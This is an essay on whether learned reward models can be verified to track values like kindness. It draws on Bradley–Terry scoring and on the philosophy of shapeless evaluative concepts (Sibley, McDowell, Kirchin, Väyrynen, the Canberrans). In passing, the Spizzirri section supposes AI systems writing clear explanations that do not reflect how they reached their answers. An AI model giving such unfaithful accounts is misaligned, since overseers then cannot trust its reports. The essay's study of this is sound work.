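# Learned Reward Models and the Verification of Values That Lack Codifiable Criteria

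## Reward models, evaluative concepts and what verification would mean

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a reply and returns a score for the reply. People or other AI systems compare replies, and developers train the reward model on these comparisons, then use its scores to train or steer a language model. Developers use this method when they cannot write down what they want. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) traces the method to problems where the goal is hard to specify but people can still pick the better of two results. Helpfulness, good writing and kindness are goals of this sort. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) calls reward models the most direct encoding of human values in AI systems.

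Checking whether a reward model has a value right is harder than checking most software. A programmer can check a sorting function against a definition of "sorted". Many philosophers hold that kindness has no such definition, or none that avoids words like "considerate", which are themselves evaluative. If they are right, there is no independent specification to check the model against.

### From preference pairs to a score

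Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her father died on Tuesday and that she can't stop tidying his flat. The developer samples two replies. In reply A, the chatbot says it is sorry, remarks that tidying can be a way of staying near someone, and asks what he was like. In reply B, it offers condolences, lists the stages of grief and recommends a counsellor. An annotator marks A as better. The prompt, the two replies and the mark make up one preference pair. Annotators can also rank more than two replies. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system, they ranked four to nine replies per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

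A preference pair records which response the annotator chose but not why, so it doesn't show whether they picked A because it was kinder or because it was shorter. It usually omits the strength of the preference too, since developers mostly reduce graded ratings to "chosen" and "rejected".

To get from pairs to scores, developers borrow a model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength *p*, a positive number, and that a judge picks A over B with probability *p*(A) / (*p*(A) + *p*(B)). Now write each strength as the exponential of a score *r*, which can be any number at all, and divide top and bottom by the strength of A. The result is the Bradley–Terry formula in the form that reward models use:

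$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r(A)-r(B)))}$$

Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 gives more than 99%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score changes no probability. The scale therefore has no zero point and no score at which a reply starts to count as kind, so a reward model of this type can rank replies but cannot on its own sort them into kind and unkind.

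The network that produces *r* is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top. The layer turns the network's internal representation of the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one) into a single number. For each pair, the training program computes a loss,

$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{chosen preferred to rejected})$$

and adjusts the network's weights to make it smaller. If the network puts reply A two points above B, the loss is 0.13. If it scores them level, the loss is 0.69, and if it puts B two points above A, 2.13. The slope of the loss also depends on the error. Widening the gap by a small amount lowers the loss about seven times as fast in the wrongly ordered case as in the rightly ordered one, so the pairs that the network gets wrong do most of the teaching. Over the whole dataset, training looks for the scores that make the annotators' choices most probable.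 Kindness comes into this only so far as it moved the annotators.

### Reward models that write out a verdict

The network just described is a scalar reward model, which takes in text and outputs one number. A generative reward model is a language model that takes in the prompt and both replies and writes its verdict as text, often after reasoning about each reply. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the training rule for the simplest version, which is to raise the probability of the label, "A" or "B", that matches the human choice. When the model reasons first, developers commonly train it by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes the usual reward as 1 if the verdict matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) uses a reward of this kind to train a model to judge the quality of stories,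 then uses that reward model to train a story writer.

A checker can read the written reasons, but they are weaker evidence than they look, because a reward that depends only on the verdict does not penalize bad reasoning that reaches the right verdict. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* therefore proposes scoring the reasons as well.

Researchers disagree about which kind judges better. According to Lambert, generative models tend to score lower on tests of reward models. Wang and colleagues trained one of each kind on the same labelled pairs, starting from the same three-billion-parameter language model, and the generative one ranked replies much better. Most of that advantage disappeared when they used each one as the reward signal to train another model. The disagreement doesn't matter much for verification, since both kinds learn from the same human labels.

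Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. This leaves the language model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes replies to many prompts, and an algorithm changes its weights to make high-scoring replies more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. A generative reward model has no ready-made score, so developers often use the probability it gives to the verdict that a reply beats some reference reply, while Wang and colleagues count how many rival replies each one beats. All these methods optimise for high scores, which can produce replies quite unlike any that the annotators saw.

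### A sorted list and a kind reply

Some targets need no reward model because they are codifiable, meaning that conditions containing no evaluative words determine whether the target has been met in every case, including new ones. For example, a program has sorted a list if no item in the result is larger than the one after it and the result holds the same items as the original.

Unit tests, small programs that run a piece of code and compare its output with the right answer, are in the same category. Lambert gives the example of a function for the Fibonacci numbers, which should return 0 for 0, 1 for 1 and 55 for 10. Passing these three tests doesn't prove that the function works for 11, but the definition of the sequence determines the right answer there, so anyone who doubts the function can write a fourth test. Developers train language models on such tasks using a checking program instead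 of a reward model.

A first attempt to write such a rule for a kind reply to the grieving user might require that the reply mention the death, express sympathy and give no advice she didn't ask for. A form letter can do all of that without being kind. And a reply that gives unrequested advice may be the kind one, if she has until tomorrow morning to register the death and doesn't know it. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, describe similar reversals with a broken promise, which looks wrong, then right when listeners learn that breaking it saved a life, then wrong again when they learn that more lives were lost as a result. One can always repair the rule by asking for "fitting" sympathy and ruling out "tactless" advice, but those words are evaluative, and a program that has to detect tactlessness faces the same problem as one that has to detect kindness.

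A few failed attempts to write a rule don't settle whether a longer one would succeed, but they do show why developers use examples. Lambert writes that qualities such as clarity and helpfulness lack a definitive correct answer, which confuses having no correct answer with having no written rule. A concept can lack a written rule and still have right and wrong applications. Mocking the grieving user would be unkind, for example, and nobody needs a rule to know it. The problem of verification arises when there are right answers but no rule for finding them, because a reward model couldn't be wrong if there were no right answers.

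### Thick concepts, thin concepts and correct extension

To apply an evaluative concept to something is to appraise it. Philosophers divide these concepts into thin and thick, a term Bernard Williams introduced in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* lists *good*, *bad* and *right* as thin, and *kind*, *tactful*, *selfish* and *cruel* as thick. Someone who calls an act bad says almost nothing about it beyond the appraisal, while someone who calls it selfish also says that the agent put herself ahead of others to some degree. Kindness has descriptive content too, so an accurate answer to a tax question is a good reply without being a kind one.

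Reward models tend to mix thin and thick evaluative concepts. Annotators usually answer the thin question of which reply is better, but the guidelines behind that question name several aims, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Christian and colleagues describe developers writing these guidelines and crowdworkers interpreting them. The reward model combines everything into a single number, so a high score for reply A could reflect its kindness, its accuracy or just good prose.

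The descriptive side of a thick concept gives a checker something to test. A generous act has to involve giving something of one's own, so a model that gave top generosity scores to acts with no giving in them would plainly be wrong. Conditions like this exclude some cases, but meeting them is rarely enough to show that the concept applies, because plenty of giving is showy or self-serving.

What a perfect reward model would match is the concept's correct extension. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context* (2014), takes this to be the set of all actual and possible things to which a word correctly applies, and adds that people who fully understand a word can still be wrong about what belongs in the set. Both halves of that matter. Since the set includes possible things, it covers replies that nobody has written to users nobody has met. And since competent judges, people who have mastered a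 concept and can apply it to new cases, sometimes err, matching the judges and matching the extension are different achievements. Suppose annotators regularly favour effusive condolences that bereaved people find hollow. A reward model that agreed with the annotators on every pair would then have their mistake too. (As reward models rank, the extension in question is strictly that of "kinder than", a set of pairs of replies.)

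### Three meanings of "verify"

Proof against a specification is the most demanding form of verification. An engineer states what a program must do and proves that it does so on every input. This is possible for a sorting program, but it would be possible for a reward model for kindness only if someone first defined kindness in terms a proof could use. If that definition were slightly wrong, a network proved to meet it would be wrong in the same way.

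Statistical evidence from judged cases requires much less, and no definition of kindness. The developer holds back some preference pairs from training and counts how often the reward model picks the reply that people picked, a figure known as agreement. If it does so on 900 of 1,000 pairs, the true rate for pairs of that sort very probably lies between 88% and 92%. This estimate is limited to pairs with similar sources of prompts, systems writing the replies and people judging them. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a new test, mostly from prompts that had not appeared in earlier tests, and models that led on its predecessor scored 20 or more points lower on it. Part of the drop comes from a harder format, with four replies to choose from instead of two. Even so, a score on one set of cases is a poor guide to the score on another.

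A developer about to deploy a model also needs assurance about cases that nobody has tested. Christian and colleagues show how quickly exhaustive testing becomes impractical. They had ten public reward models score every possible single-token answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" For models with the larger vocabulary, that meant about 256,000 answers. There would be some 65 billion two-token answers, and a reply to the grieving user might run to eighty tokens. Good results on shared test cases also evidently left much about these models undetermined, since the ten differed considerably in how they ranked the single tokens even though developers had trained them for similar purposes and nine were in the top twenty of a public leaderboard.

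Assurance about untested cases therefore has to rest on an argument that the test results extend to them. The specification supplies that argument for the sorted list, but something else has to supply it for the kind reply. In that case, "verification" in the useful sense means good evidence, short of proof, that the scores follow the intended value on both tested and untested replies.

### Three views

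Philosophers have been arguing since before reward models existed about whether evaluative concepts leave room for such an argument. Carried over to reward models, their positions come to this:

- On the shapelessness view, which draws on John McDowell, kind replies share no real similarity that anyone could state without evaluative words, so no test of the model exists outside the judgement of people who already grasp kindness.
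- On the pattern view, which draws on Jackson, Pettit and Smith, people could not learn to apply "kind" to new cases from a limited stock of examples unless some pattern ran through the descriptive facts, and a network can in principle learn that pattern too.
- On the no-difference view, which draws on Väyrynen, a great many non-evaluative concepts also resist definition in other terms, so kindness is no harder to check than they are.

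The disagreement is partly about concepts and partly about facts that experiments on networks and annotators can investigate. One question is whether a finite number of preference pairs can establish that a reward model has learned kindness, or whether a gentle tone would fit them equally well. Others are whether human judgements are sound enough to be the standard, and how closely reward models follow them when no objective cue reveals the answer. Written criteria, consistency tests and inspection of the network's internals might add evidence that agreement cannot provide. Any test result applies only to the replies that existed at the time, before a language model was trained to get higher scores.

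## The view that no outside test of an evaluative concept is possible

The shapelessness view owes a good deal to the philosophy of art. *Aesthetic Concepts* (Sibley 1959) starts from two kinds of remark about paintings. Anyone with normal eyes can confirm that a picture uses pale blues and has kneeling figures in the foreground, but a person with excellent eyesight may fail to see that it is serene or that it lacks balance. Sibley calls words like "serene" aesthetic terms. Applying them takes what he calls taste, which is an ability to notice things rather than a set of likes and dislikes. Much of the vocabulary for judging prose also consists of aesthetic terms, including "tightly-knit", "moving", "trite" and "sentimental".

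Aesthetic qualities depend on plainer ones. A vase is delicate because of its colour, thinness and curves. But Sibley denies that anyone could work out from these features that the vase must be delicate.

Other concepts do allow inferences like this. A figure with four equal sides and four right angles is a square. Intelligence has no such definition, but it has an open-ended list of relevant features, such as mastering facts and playing chess well. Each feature counts only in a person's favour, and with enough of them nobody can deny that the person is intelligent. The conditions for a valid contract are looser still. Offer and acceptance make a contract valid unless something voids it, such as fraud or duress. Nobody can list in advance everything that might void a contract, but someone who knows that nothing has done so can conclude that it is valid. No description of a vase in plain terms,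 however full, supports even these looser kinds of inference to the conclusion that it is delicate.

Plain features can rule out an aesthetic term. A painting of one or two bars of very pale blue and grey on a fawn ground can't be garish. Plain features can also make a term more likely to apply, as slimness and pale colours do for "delicate". But slimness and pale colours are also typical of insipid or anaemic things, and a regular metre can strengthen one poem and make another monotonous. In Sibley's view, a richer vocabulary for these features wouldn't settle whether a term applies, because the exact shade that makes one picture delicate can spoil another.

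He then imagines a man who has no taste and wants to hide it. The man observes what other people call delicate, works out some generalisations, and often says the right thing. Even when he is right, he "has not seen, but guessed". A slight change in an object could make his generalisations fail at any time. People could also tell him that something was delicate when it wasn't, and invent an explanation, and he wouldn't detect the lie. A reward model that agrees with its annotators might be in the same position, and we couldn't tell from its rate of agreement.

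Sibley thinks that critics can support aesthetic judgements. They point to a fleck of colour, try a metaphor, compare the picture with a Rembrandt, gesture, and rephrase what they have said, until the other person sees what they see. This works only on someone who already has some taste. Sibley (2001), in *Aesthetic and Non‐Aesthetic*, concludes that nobody can verify an aesthetic judgement mechanically or by appeal to rules.

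None of this automatically applies to kindness. Sibley includes "lazy", "intelligent" and "discourteous" among the concepts that do have conditions, and he allows that a man whose rules for "lazy" usually gave the right answer would be starting to grasp the concept. So on his account, a reward model for courtesy might be easier to test than one for elegant prose. John McDowell later extended the view to moral concepts.

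### McDowell's argument

McDowell's "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981) is about evaluative concepts in general, thick and thin. His opponents were R. M. Hare and J. L. Mackie, who, as he reads them, hold that the world contains no values for people to detect. On that view, someone who calls an act courageous responds to some plain feature that the act really has and separately adds an attitude, such as admiration. McDowell calls separating the two "disentangling".

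If disentangling always works, the plain feature alone determines which acts the word applies to. McDowell points out, in a passage quoted in Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, that a stranger to the community could then learn which acts people call courageous "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration". McDowell doubts that this is always possible, and his argument relies on a principle that both sides accept.

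Supervenience is the principle that there can be no evaluative difference without some non-evaluative difference. If one reply is kind and another is not, their wording or circumstances must also differ. McDowell's main point is that supervenience doesn't imply that all kind replies share some non-evaluative feature that the others lack. It guarantees only that two cases alike in every non-evaluative respect get the same verdict, and it doesn't limit how varied the cases with that verdict can be.

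Suppose someone tosses a coin once for each number from 1 to 1,000 and lists the numbers that came up heads. Every listed number differs arithmetically from every unlisted one, at least in size, so the list satisfies supervenience. But no arithmetical property unites the listed numbers, and a mathematician who had seen which of the first 500 were on the list could only guess at the rest. Kind acts, unlike these numbers, are not a random collection. McDowell suggests that their kindness unites them, and that someone who could detect only their non-evaluative features might find no more order in them than the mathematician finds in the list.

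McDowell writes that however many kind acts one describes in non-evaluative terms, "there may be no way, expressible at the level supervened upon", of grouping just those acts together. In that case, there may be no non-evaluative word that a person could master and then apply correctly to new cases. Inventing one would not help either. McDowell adds in a footnote that people might be able to learn it only if they had already mastered the evaluative word.

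Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, explains the shape of a concept as whatever all the things that fall under it really have in common. A concept is shapeless in the relevant sense if that common element is evaluative. Her example is tact. Slipping out of a conversation unnoticed can be tactful, and so can staying and drawing attention to oneself. Interrupting a speaker is usually impolite, but it is tactful if it stops him from making an embarrassing blunder.

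McDowell concludes only that evaluative concepts may be shapeless. He has shown that supervenience allows this, but not that kindness or courage is in fact shapeless. His followers have supported that stronger claim mostly with examples.

### The outsider and the chocolate

The usual thought experiment has an anthropologist visit a community and try to predict how its members will apply one of their evaluative words. She may record only non-evaluative features, and she may not consider what the members see in the acts they praise. In Croom's example, she decides that "courageous" means showing strength and determination in the face of conflict. This definition wrongly includes a man in a hospital who wants to read in peace and goes round resolutely slapping the crying babies. She can't fix it by requiring the determination to be of an appropriate kind, because "appropriate" is itself evaluative.

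Kirchin (2017), in *Thick Evaluation*, builds up a longer example. It may be cruel to refuse chocolate to a small child who badly wants it. If there is a risk that her teeth will rot, refusing may be kind. If somebody has just hurt her feelings, it may be kinder to share despite the risk to her teeth. If nothing else will stop her tears and she won't learn a bad habit from it, it may even be kind to give her more than the other children, although that is unfair.

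The anthropologist can write all this down as a list. An act is kind if it has features *a*, *b* and *c*, or *b*, *c* and *d*, or *e*, *f* and *g*, and so on. But tomorrow's act may have *a*, *b* and *c* together with a new feature *x* that makes it cruel, and she couldn't have predicted that from the list. Kirchin calls this "outrunning", meaning that no non-evaluative description of the cases so far settles how the evaluative concept applies to new ones.

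He is sympathetic to the view these cases are meant to support, but he finds the argument from them weaker than its supporters have thought. If there were only finitely many ways for an act to be kind, even 20,005 of them, a patient outsider could in principle list them all. Kindness therefore outruns every such list only if there are infinitely many ways, and the chocolate case contains about four. To be confident that the twists go on forever, one must already believe that no non-evaluative description could capture kindness, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

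Kirchin does think that a claim about knowledge survives. The outsider might hit on the right pattern, but she could never know that she had, because she would always have to wonder about the next *x*. People who grasp kindness, by contrast, apply the word to new cases with reasonable confidence. He takes that as some evidence, though not proof, that they are not tracking a non-evaluative pattern.

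The requirement that the list be infinite matters less for a chatbot. There are finitely many replies of a fixed length, so a complete list of the kind replies exists in principle for any given user and situation, though it would be far too long for anyone to compile. Kirchin says it makes little difference whether the outsider's list is infinite or just extremely long. Either way, she can check only a tiny part of it and has to rely on some pattern for the rest.

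### Not in the meaning, or not there at all

The claim that kindness has no non-evaluative shape has a weak reading and a strong one, and Väyrynen finds McDowell's wording open to both. On the weak reading, no non-evaluative grouping is part of the meaning of "kind", so a person could understand the word perfectly without knowing what kind acts have in common in non-evaluative terms. On the strong reading, no such grouping exists, either as part of the word's meaning or outside it.

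Only the strong reading rules out an outside test. The weak reading allows for a case like Väyrynen's crude hedonist, who holds that being good is being pleasant, and that this is a discovery about goodness no one could make just by reflecting on the word "good". If kind replies similarly turned out to share some complicated non-evaluative feature, a checker could test a reward model for that feature, even if dictionaries don't mention it.

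The anthropologist's failure cannot settle which reading is right. Roberts shows this by asking which of several theories of what "tactful" means the failure refutes. It refutes Hare's theory, on which the meaning of "tactful" includes a non-evaluative description that picks out all the tactful acts. But it is compatible with another theory, on which a tactful act is good because of certain non-evaluative features, and the meaning of the word indicates only roughly what sort of features they are, such as ones to do with concern for other people's feelings. The exact features exist and recur from case to case, but they are very hard to detect without making the evaluations first. An outsider is therefore very unlikely to succeed if this theory is true, and cannot succeed if tact is shapeless, because then there are no such features to detect.

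This difference has no practical importance for a human anthropologist, who fails in both cases, but it could be decisive for a neural network. A network with billions of adjustable weights, trained on a few hundred thousand labelled pairs, may be able to learn a pattern that is too intricate for a person with a notebook. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that such a pattern must exist.

There is little evidence for the strong reading. Väyrynen found no direct argument for it in the literature. The strongest conclusion he saw anyone defend was Kirchin's, that evaluative concepts could be shapeless for all anyone knows. Väyrynen replies that the claim could equally be false, though his main criticism is that many non-evaluative concepts would be shapeless too. Roberts agrees that there is no conclusive argument for shapelessness and adds that there is none against it.

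Uncodifiability and moral particularism are both easy to mistake for shapelessness. Uncodifiability, the lack of a complete set of non-evaluative rules, follows from shapelessness, because rules need a shared pattern to capture. But it doesn't imply shapelessness, because kind acts might share a pattern too complex for anyone to state. Roberts describes moral particularism, which Jonathan Dancy has done most to defend, as the view that no true and useful principles determine what an act must be like to be tactful, and she thinks that anyone who accepts shapelessness has to accept it. Graff (2024) describes it as the view that moral reasoning needs no principles, and warns against confusing it with uncodifiability, which is weaker. Martha Nussbaum, for instance, accepts uncodifiability but still gives moral rules a limited role, so long as a person with good judgement decides when they apply.

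Uncodifiability alone does not prevent a reward model from working, because a network can learn a pattern that nobody has stated. Developers have a harder problem if there is no pattern to learn.

### A reward model without an answer key

Suppose the strong reading is true. An answer key for a kindness reward model would have to take any two replies, with the situation they respond to, and correctly identify the kinder one without relying on anyone's grasp of kindness. A table of cases that people have already judged would not work, because it has no entry for a new case. A checklist in non-evaluative terms would cover new cases, but some of its verdicts would be wrong, and no further checklist could identify which ones.

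"Outside" here means outside the concept, not outside the company that built the model. Nothing in McDowell counts against a developer hiring a fresh group of people who understand kindness and comparing their verdicts with the model's scores. Some mechanical checks are also still possible. Just as a painting in pale greys can't be garish, a reply to the grieving user that consists of the word "refrigerator" forty times can't be kind, and a program can confirm that the reward model gives it a low score. Such checks can expose a bad model but can't establish that a model is good.

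Statistical estimates also remain valid. Agreement on held-back pairs still indicates how often the model will agree with people on other pairs from the same source, whether or not kind replies have anything in common. A pollster can estimate a candidate's support without knowing what her supporters have in common. But developers would lose a reason to extend the result to other sources. They couldn't argue that the new replies resemble the tested ones in the respects that matter, because no list of non-evaluative respects would be the right one.

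Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on shapelessness. He considers methods that represent human values as a formal object, such as a reward model or a written set of principles, and then optimise towards it. He argues that no such method can by itself keep an AI system aligned as it becomes more capable and meets new situations, and he gives three reasons. The first is Hume's point that descriptive facts never entail what ought to be the case. An annotator who picks reply A may be expressing a deep conviction, a whim or a misreading, and the recorded choice is identical in each case. The second is Isaiah Berlin's claim that human values are plural and have no common measure, which conflicts with any method that puts every reply on a single scale. The third is that AI systems change the world in which people apply their concepts. Once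 a system can write clear explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer, "transparent" can mean either that an explanation is clear or that it is accurate, which nobody had needed to separate before.

Some of these grounds are stronger objections to verification than others. Hume's point is about entailment, but a developer may want only good evidence, short of proof. If the gap between "is" and "ought" made such evidence worthless, nobody could tell whether a child had learned what kindness is either. Berlin's point does count against the Bradley–Terry score, which makes any two replies comparable by construction, but it is a stronger objection to a reward model that combines honesty, helpfulness and kindness than to one for kindness alone. The point about changing concepts is the closest to McDowell's, since it describes a kind of outrunning that the machines themselves cause.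 Spizzirri holds that retraining on new human preferences won't fix this, because people express those preferences in the old vocabulary. But people draw new distinctions when they need them, as he does with "transparent". His more serious worry is that raters may be unable to tell from the output whether an explanation is faithful. He proposes letting values develop through interaction instead of specifying them, but concedes that verifying such values would be at least as hard.

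### Learning from examples without a shared form of life

Graff writes about artificial moral agents, meaning systems that make moral decisions on their own, but his argument applies to any network that learns a value from labelled cases. He begins with systems that follow written rules. A care robot reminds an elderly man to take his medicine, and the man refuses. Whether the robot should alert his family depends partly on whether the family is overbearing or appropriately concerned. People show appropriate concern in their tone of voice, in how often they visit, and in too many other ways for any set of rules to cover.

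A network trained on examples doesn't need the rules. In 2006 Marcello Guarini trained one on the moral intuitions of 60 students, and it extended them to new cases with some accuracy. Graff's objection to this approach comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who observed that any finite set of examples can be continued in indefinitely many ways. (Saul Kripke later developed this into a general scepticism about meaning.) Human learners still mostly continue in the same way, which Wittgenstein attributed to a shared "form of life". Graff takes this to include both biology and upbringing. Children look where an adult points and laugh at what others laugh at. When they do something wrong, somebody asks them how they would feel if it happened to them, and they understand the question. A network gets a label that marks the act as wrong, perhaps with a number for how wrong, but has none of the background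 that helps a child understand what the label means.

Graff allows that a network might learn to act rightly as well as a good person does, or better, but he concludes that people could not tell. People judge each other's moral competence partly by the reasons a person gives, the tone in which she gives them, and how she takes correction. A network offers none of this, so observers have only its past behavior to go on, which is consistent with many different future behaviors. Suppose the care robot has learned to stop a patient on a gluten-free diet from buying bread. It may have learned to prevent harm from gluten, or to react to things shaped like loaves. Observers can't tell which until a shop starts to sell gluten-free bread and the robot either allows the patient to buy it or doesn't.

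Part of this argument is out of date. Its experimental evidence comes from image classifiers from 2013, which changed their answers when researchers altered a picture in ways that people could hardly see. Graff also writes that one can't ask a network to imagine a situation from another person's point of view, but one can ask a language model to do this, and it will answer, give reasons and revise its verdict when someone objects. His description still fits a scalar reward model, which can do none of these things. A generative reward model writes out its reasons, although training that rewards only the verdict does little to make those reasons good.

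Graff's doubt that training cases can include everything on which a moral verdict depends has held up better. He thinks text is an easy case because the written message is all there is for the network to respond to. But whether a reply is kind can depend on facts that the message leaves out. Two bereaved users might type the same message when only one of them has a legal deadline in the morning, and the kind reply to her might be the wrong reply to the other. A reward model that receives only the text has to give that reply the same score in both cases.

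### Is a trained reward model an outsider?

McDowell's argument is about someone who approaches an evaluative practice from outside, so whether it applies to a reward model depends on whether the model is outside the practice in the same sense.

In one respect, a learned reward model looks like a clear case of an outsider. It takes in a string of tokens and does arithmetic on them. It has no stake in anyone's kindness, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has ever been kind or unkind to it in a way that mattered to it. In training it gets verdicts without the concerns behind them, as the anthropologist does by following a member of the community around and taking notes.

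But Kirchin insists that the anthropologist may not draw on evaluative concepts of her own or try to imagine being one of the people she studies. Real anthropologists do both, and he thinks that when they succeed they are becoming insiders. A reward model that starts as a language model fails to meet these conditions even before it is trained on preference pairs. It was first trained on an enormous quantity of human writing, in which people call each other kind and cruel, argue about who deserved it, apologise, and explain to children why something was mean. Whatever it learned from this, it did not start from non-evaluative descriptions alone. McDowell wasn't considering a learner like that, so his argument doesn't settle its case.

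Suppose a perfect reward model's scores matched "kinder than" in every possible case, where each case includes whatever circumstances matter. We could then define "K-higher" as "gets a higher score from this network". This definition contains no evaluative terms, only a very long calculation, so it would seem to pick out exactly the non-evaluative grouping that, on the strong reading, doesn't exist.

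A defender of shapelessness has two answers. The first is that a calculation with billions of fitted weights isn't a real similarity between the replies it scores, any more than a formula that happened to fit the coin-toss list would be a real similarity between the numbers. The second comes from McDowell's footnote about invented words. Nobody could have arrived at "K-higher" without the verdicts of people who already understood kindness, so the word depends on their concept. Both answers are fair, but they allow that shapelessness is compatible with a perfect reward model. If it is, shapelessness can't show that reward models must fail. It shows at most that nobody could confirm that one had succeeded without relying on people who grasp kindness.

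The remaining practical question is which of the two kinds of learner a given reward model is, since we would expect them to make different errors. People who understand kindness make mistakes in hard cases, but they don't usually change their minds about a condolence because someone has put it in bullet points. Sibley's man without taste might, because he generalises from whatever accompanied the right answer in the cases he studied. Researchers can look for such errors without defining kindness, but they need someone who can tell which changes to a reply make it less kind and which make no difference.

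## The view that there must be a pattern a learner can find

People learn the word "kind" from a limited number of examples, then apply it to new acts and mostly agree with each other. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that nobody could explain this if kind acts had nothing in common. They conclude that learners must be detecting something these acts share, even if it is enormously complex and no learner can say what it is. In *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, Tsu (2012) calls them the Canberrans and defends shapelessness against them.

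A reward model also learns from a limited number of examples. If the Canberrans are right, there is something for it to find.

### What four games have in common

Wittgenstein thought that games have no common feature apart from being games. They have a family resemblance, meaning that each one resembles some of the others in some respect. If kind acts are like this, it seems to follow that they are shapeless. The Canberrans deny that it follows, and Tsu illustrates their reasoning by supposing that there are only four games, G1 to G4. G1 and G2 share a feature F1, G2 and G3 share F2, and G3 and G4 share F3.

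Suppose the only games are patience, poker, chess and peg solitaire. Patience and poker use cards, poker and chess have an opponent, and chess and peg solitaire use a board. None of these features belongs to all four games. But every game uses cards, has an opponent or uses a board, and the Canberrans count this "disjunctive commonality" as a pattern.

A disjunction can look like a cheat, since any four things share the property of being G1, G2, G3 or G4. Tsu replies for the Canberrans that their disjunction lists features, not games. When somebody invents draughts, a list of earlier games gives no guidance about it, while a list of features correctly makes it a game because it has an opponent and a board. But the list of features also makes a lawsuit a game, since a lawsuit has an opponent. A correct disjunction would need more clauses, and narrower ones. The Canberrans haven't produced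 one for games or for kindness. They infer that it exists from people's ability to tell, "given a large enough diet of examples", whether something new is a game.

### Other explanations of how people learn

This is an inference to the best explanation, so a rival explanation that works equally well would undermine it. Tsu collects several.

Jay Garfield objects that human minds are limited, so people could learn a common element only if it were short and clear, and in that case somebody would surely have written it down by now. Tsu adds that the Canberrans must explain how people learn a pattern too complex to put into words. Neural networks now provide an explanation, since a network that recognises handwriting has adjusted its weights to a pattern that nobody can state. Garfield's objection therefore fails, because a pattern can be learnable without being statable.

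John Horty explains competence with a concept as a grasp of defaults, which are generalisations that hold unless something defeats them. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety flies, then withdraws the inference on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. Tsu points out that the Canberrans can't simply call the shared feature defeasible, because a feature that some birds lack isn't shared. But Horty's example is about what people infer once they know that something is a bird, and the Canberrans asked how people decide what to call a bird. Defaults could also guide how people apply a concept, so that giving a child chocolate counts as kind unless something defeats this. A learner then has to recognise what defeats it in new cases, and that ability needs explaining just as much as the original one did.

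The psychologist Eleanor Rosch offers a better alternative, which Jonathan Dancy used against the Canberrans. On her account, people learn the features of typical members of a category, and no feature has to belong to every member. People identify a robin as a bird faster than they identify a penguin as one. This delay would have no obvious explanation if everyone had learned to identify birds by one feature that robins and penguins share equally. The Canberrans could answer that "close enough to a typical bird" is also a pattern, and that a program could compute it. But closeness to a robin isn't what makes a penguin a bird, and some bats are closer to a robin in size and flight than an ostrich is. So Rosch's account explains how people classify most new cases when the category has no common feature, and it predicts that they will have trouble with unusual ones. The Canberrans' claim that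 there must be a pattern is therefore too strong.

Tsu builds another reply from McDowell, on which the pattern is in the people who respond to the acts. He gives the example of an ageing man who puts on colourful costumes and dances for his even older parents. A Chinese observer sees this as filial piety. A foreigner could watch several such performances, notice everything they have in common, and still not know why anyone calls them pious, because he doesn't share the observer's form of life. McDowell says only that the acts need not have a shape, while the Canberrans say they must. His account is coherent, which is enough for him to win the argument.

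His reply only moves the pattern, though, to the relation between the facts of a case and the verdict a given community would reach. That relation has some regularity because people are finite and respond to what they find out about an act. A network could learn it by learning enough about the community as well as the acts, and a language model trained on human writing has had plenty of opportunity to do so. But it would learn what people call kind, which sometimes differs from what is kind.

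### Jade, grue and measures of similarity

The Canberrans also argue, without relying on learning, that words apply to things because of how those things are. People who defend abortion have to explain why they oppose infanticide, and people who call contraception wrong because it is unnatural have to explain why they don't object to spectacles. If the acts that people call right were just "a mess" when described in non-moral terms, it would be incredible that people apply "right" so consistently to those acts and no others.

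Tsu divides the principle into two claims. The first is that if two things have similar natural features, the same word applies to both unless there is a good reason why not. McDowell can accept this, since it is a close relative of supervenience. The second is that if two things have dissimilar natural features, the same word doesn't apply to both unless there is a good reason why it should. Only the second claim conflicts with shapelessness. The examples of abortion and spectacles don't support it, because both are challenges to someone who treats similar things differently.

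The view also has counterexamples. People consistently call both jadeite and nephrite jade, although the two differ in chemical composition and structure and can differ in colour. Tsu's more artificial example is the word "grue", which applies to whatever looks green if examined up to today and to whatever looks blue if examined later. A person could always use the word correctly, although the things it covers are of quite different colours.

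A defender of the Canberrans could say that all jade shares the feature of being either jadeite or nephrite. Tsu thinks this is too trivial to help anyone codify morality, but such a feature can be useful for checking. A laboratory that can detect both minerals can test whether any green stone is jade. Similarly, if kindness came in two varieties, each with a chemical signature, verifying a reward model would be easy. A disjunction is useless to a checker if nobody knows its members or can tell whether the list is complete.

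Tsu's most damaging point is that "similar" means nothing until somebody chooses a measure of similarity. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (Guarini 2010) shows that any two moral cases have infinitely many similarities, because the agent in each is not identical to one fish, nor to two fish, nor to three, and so on. One can generate infinitely many differences in the same way. If every similarity counts, kind acts trivially have something in common, but so do the numbers on the coin-toss list. Canberrans who hold that only some similarities count have to say which ones.

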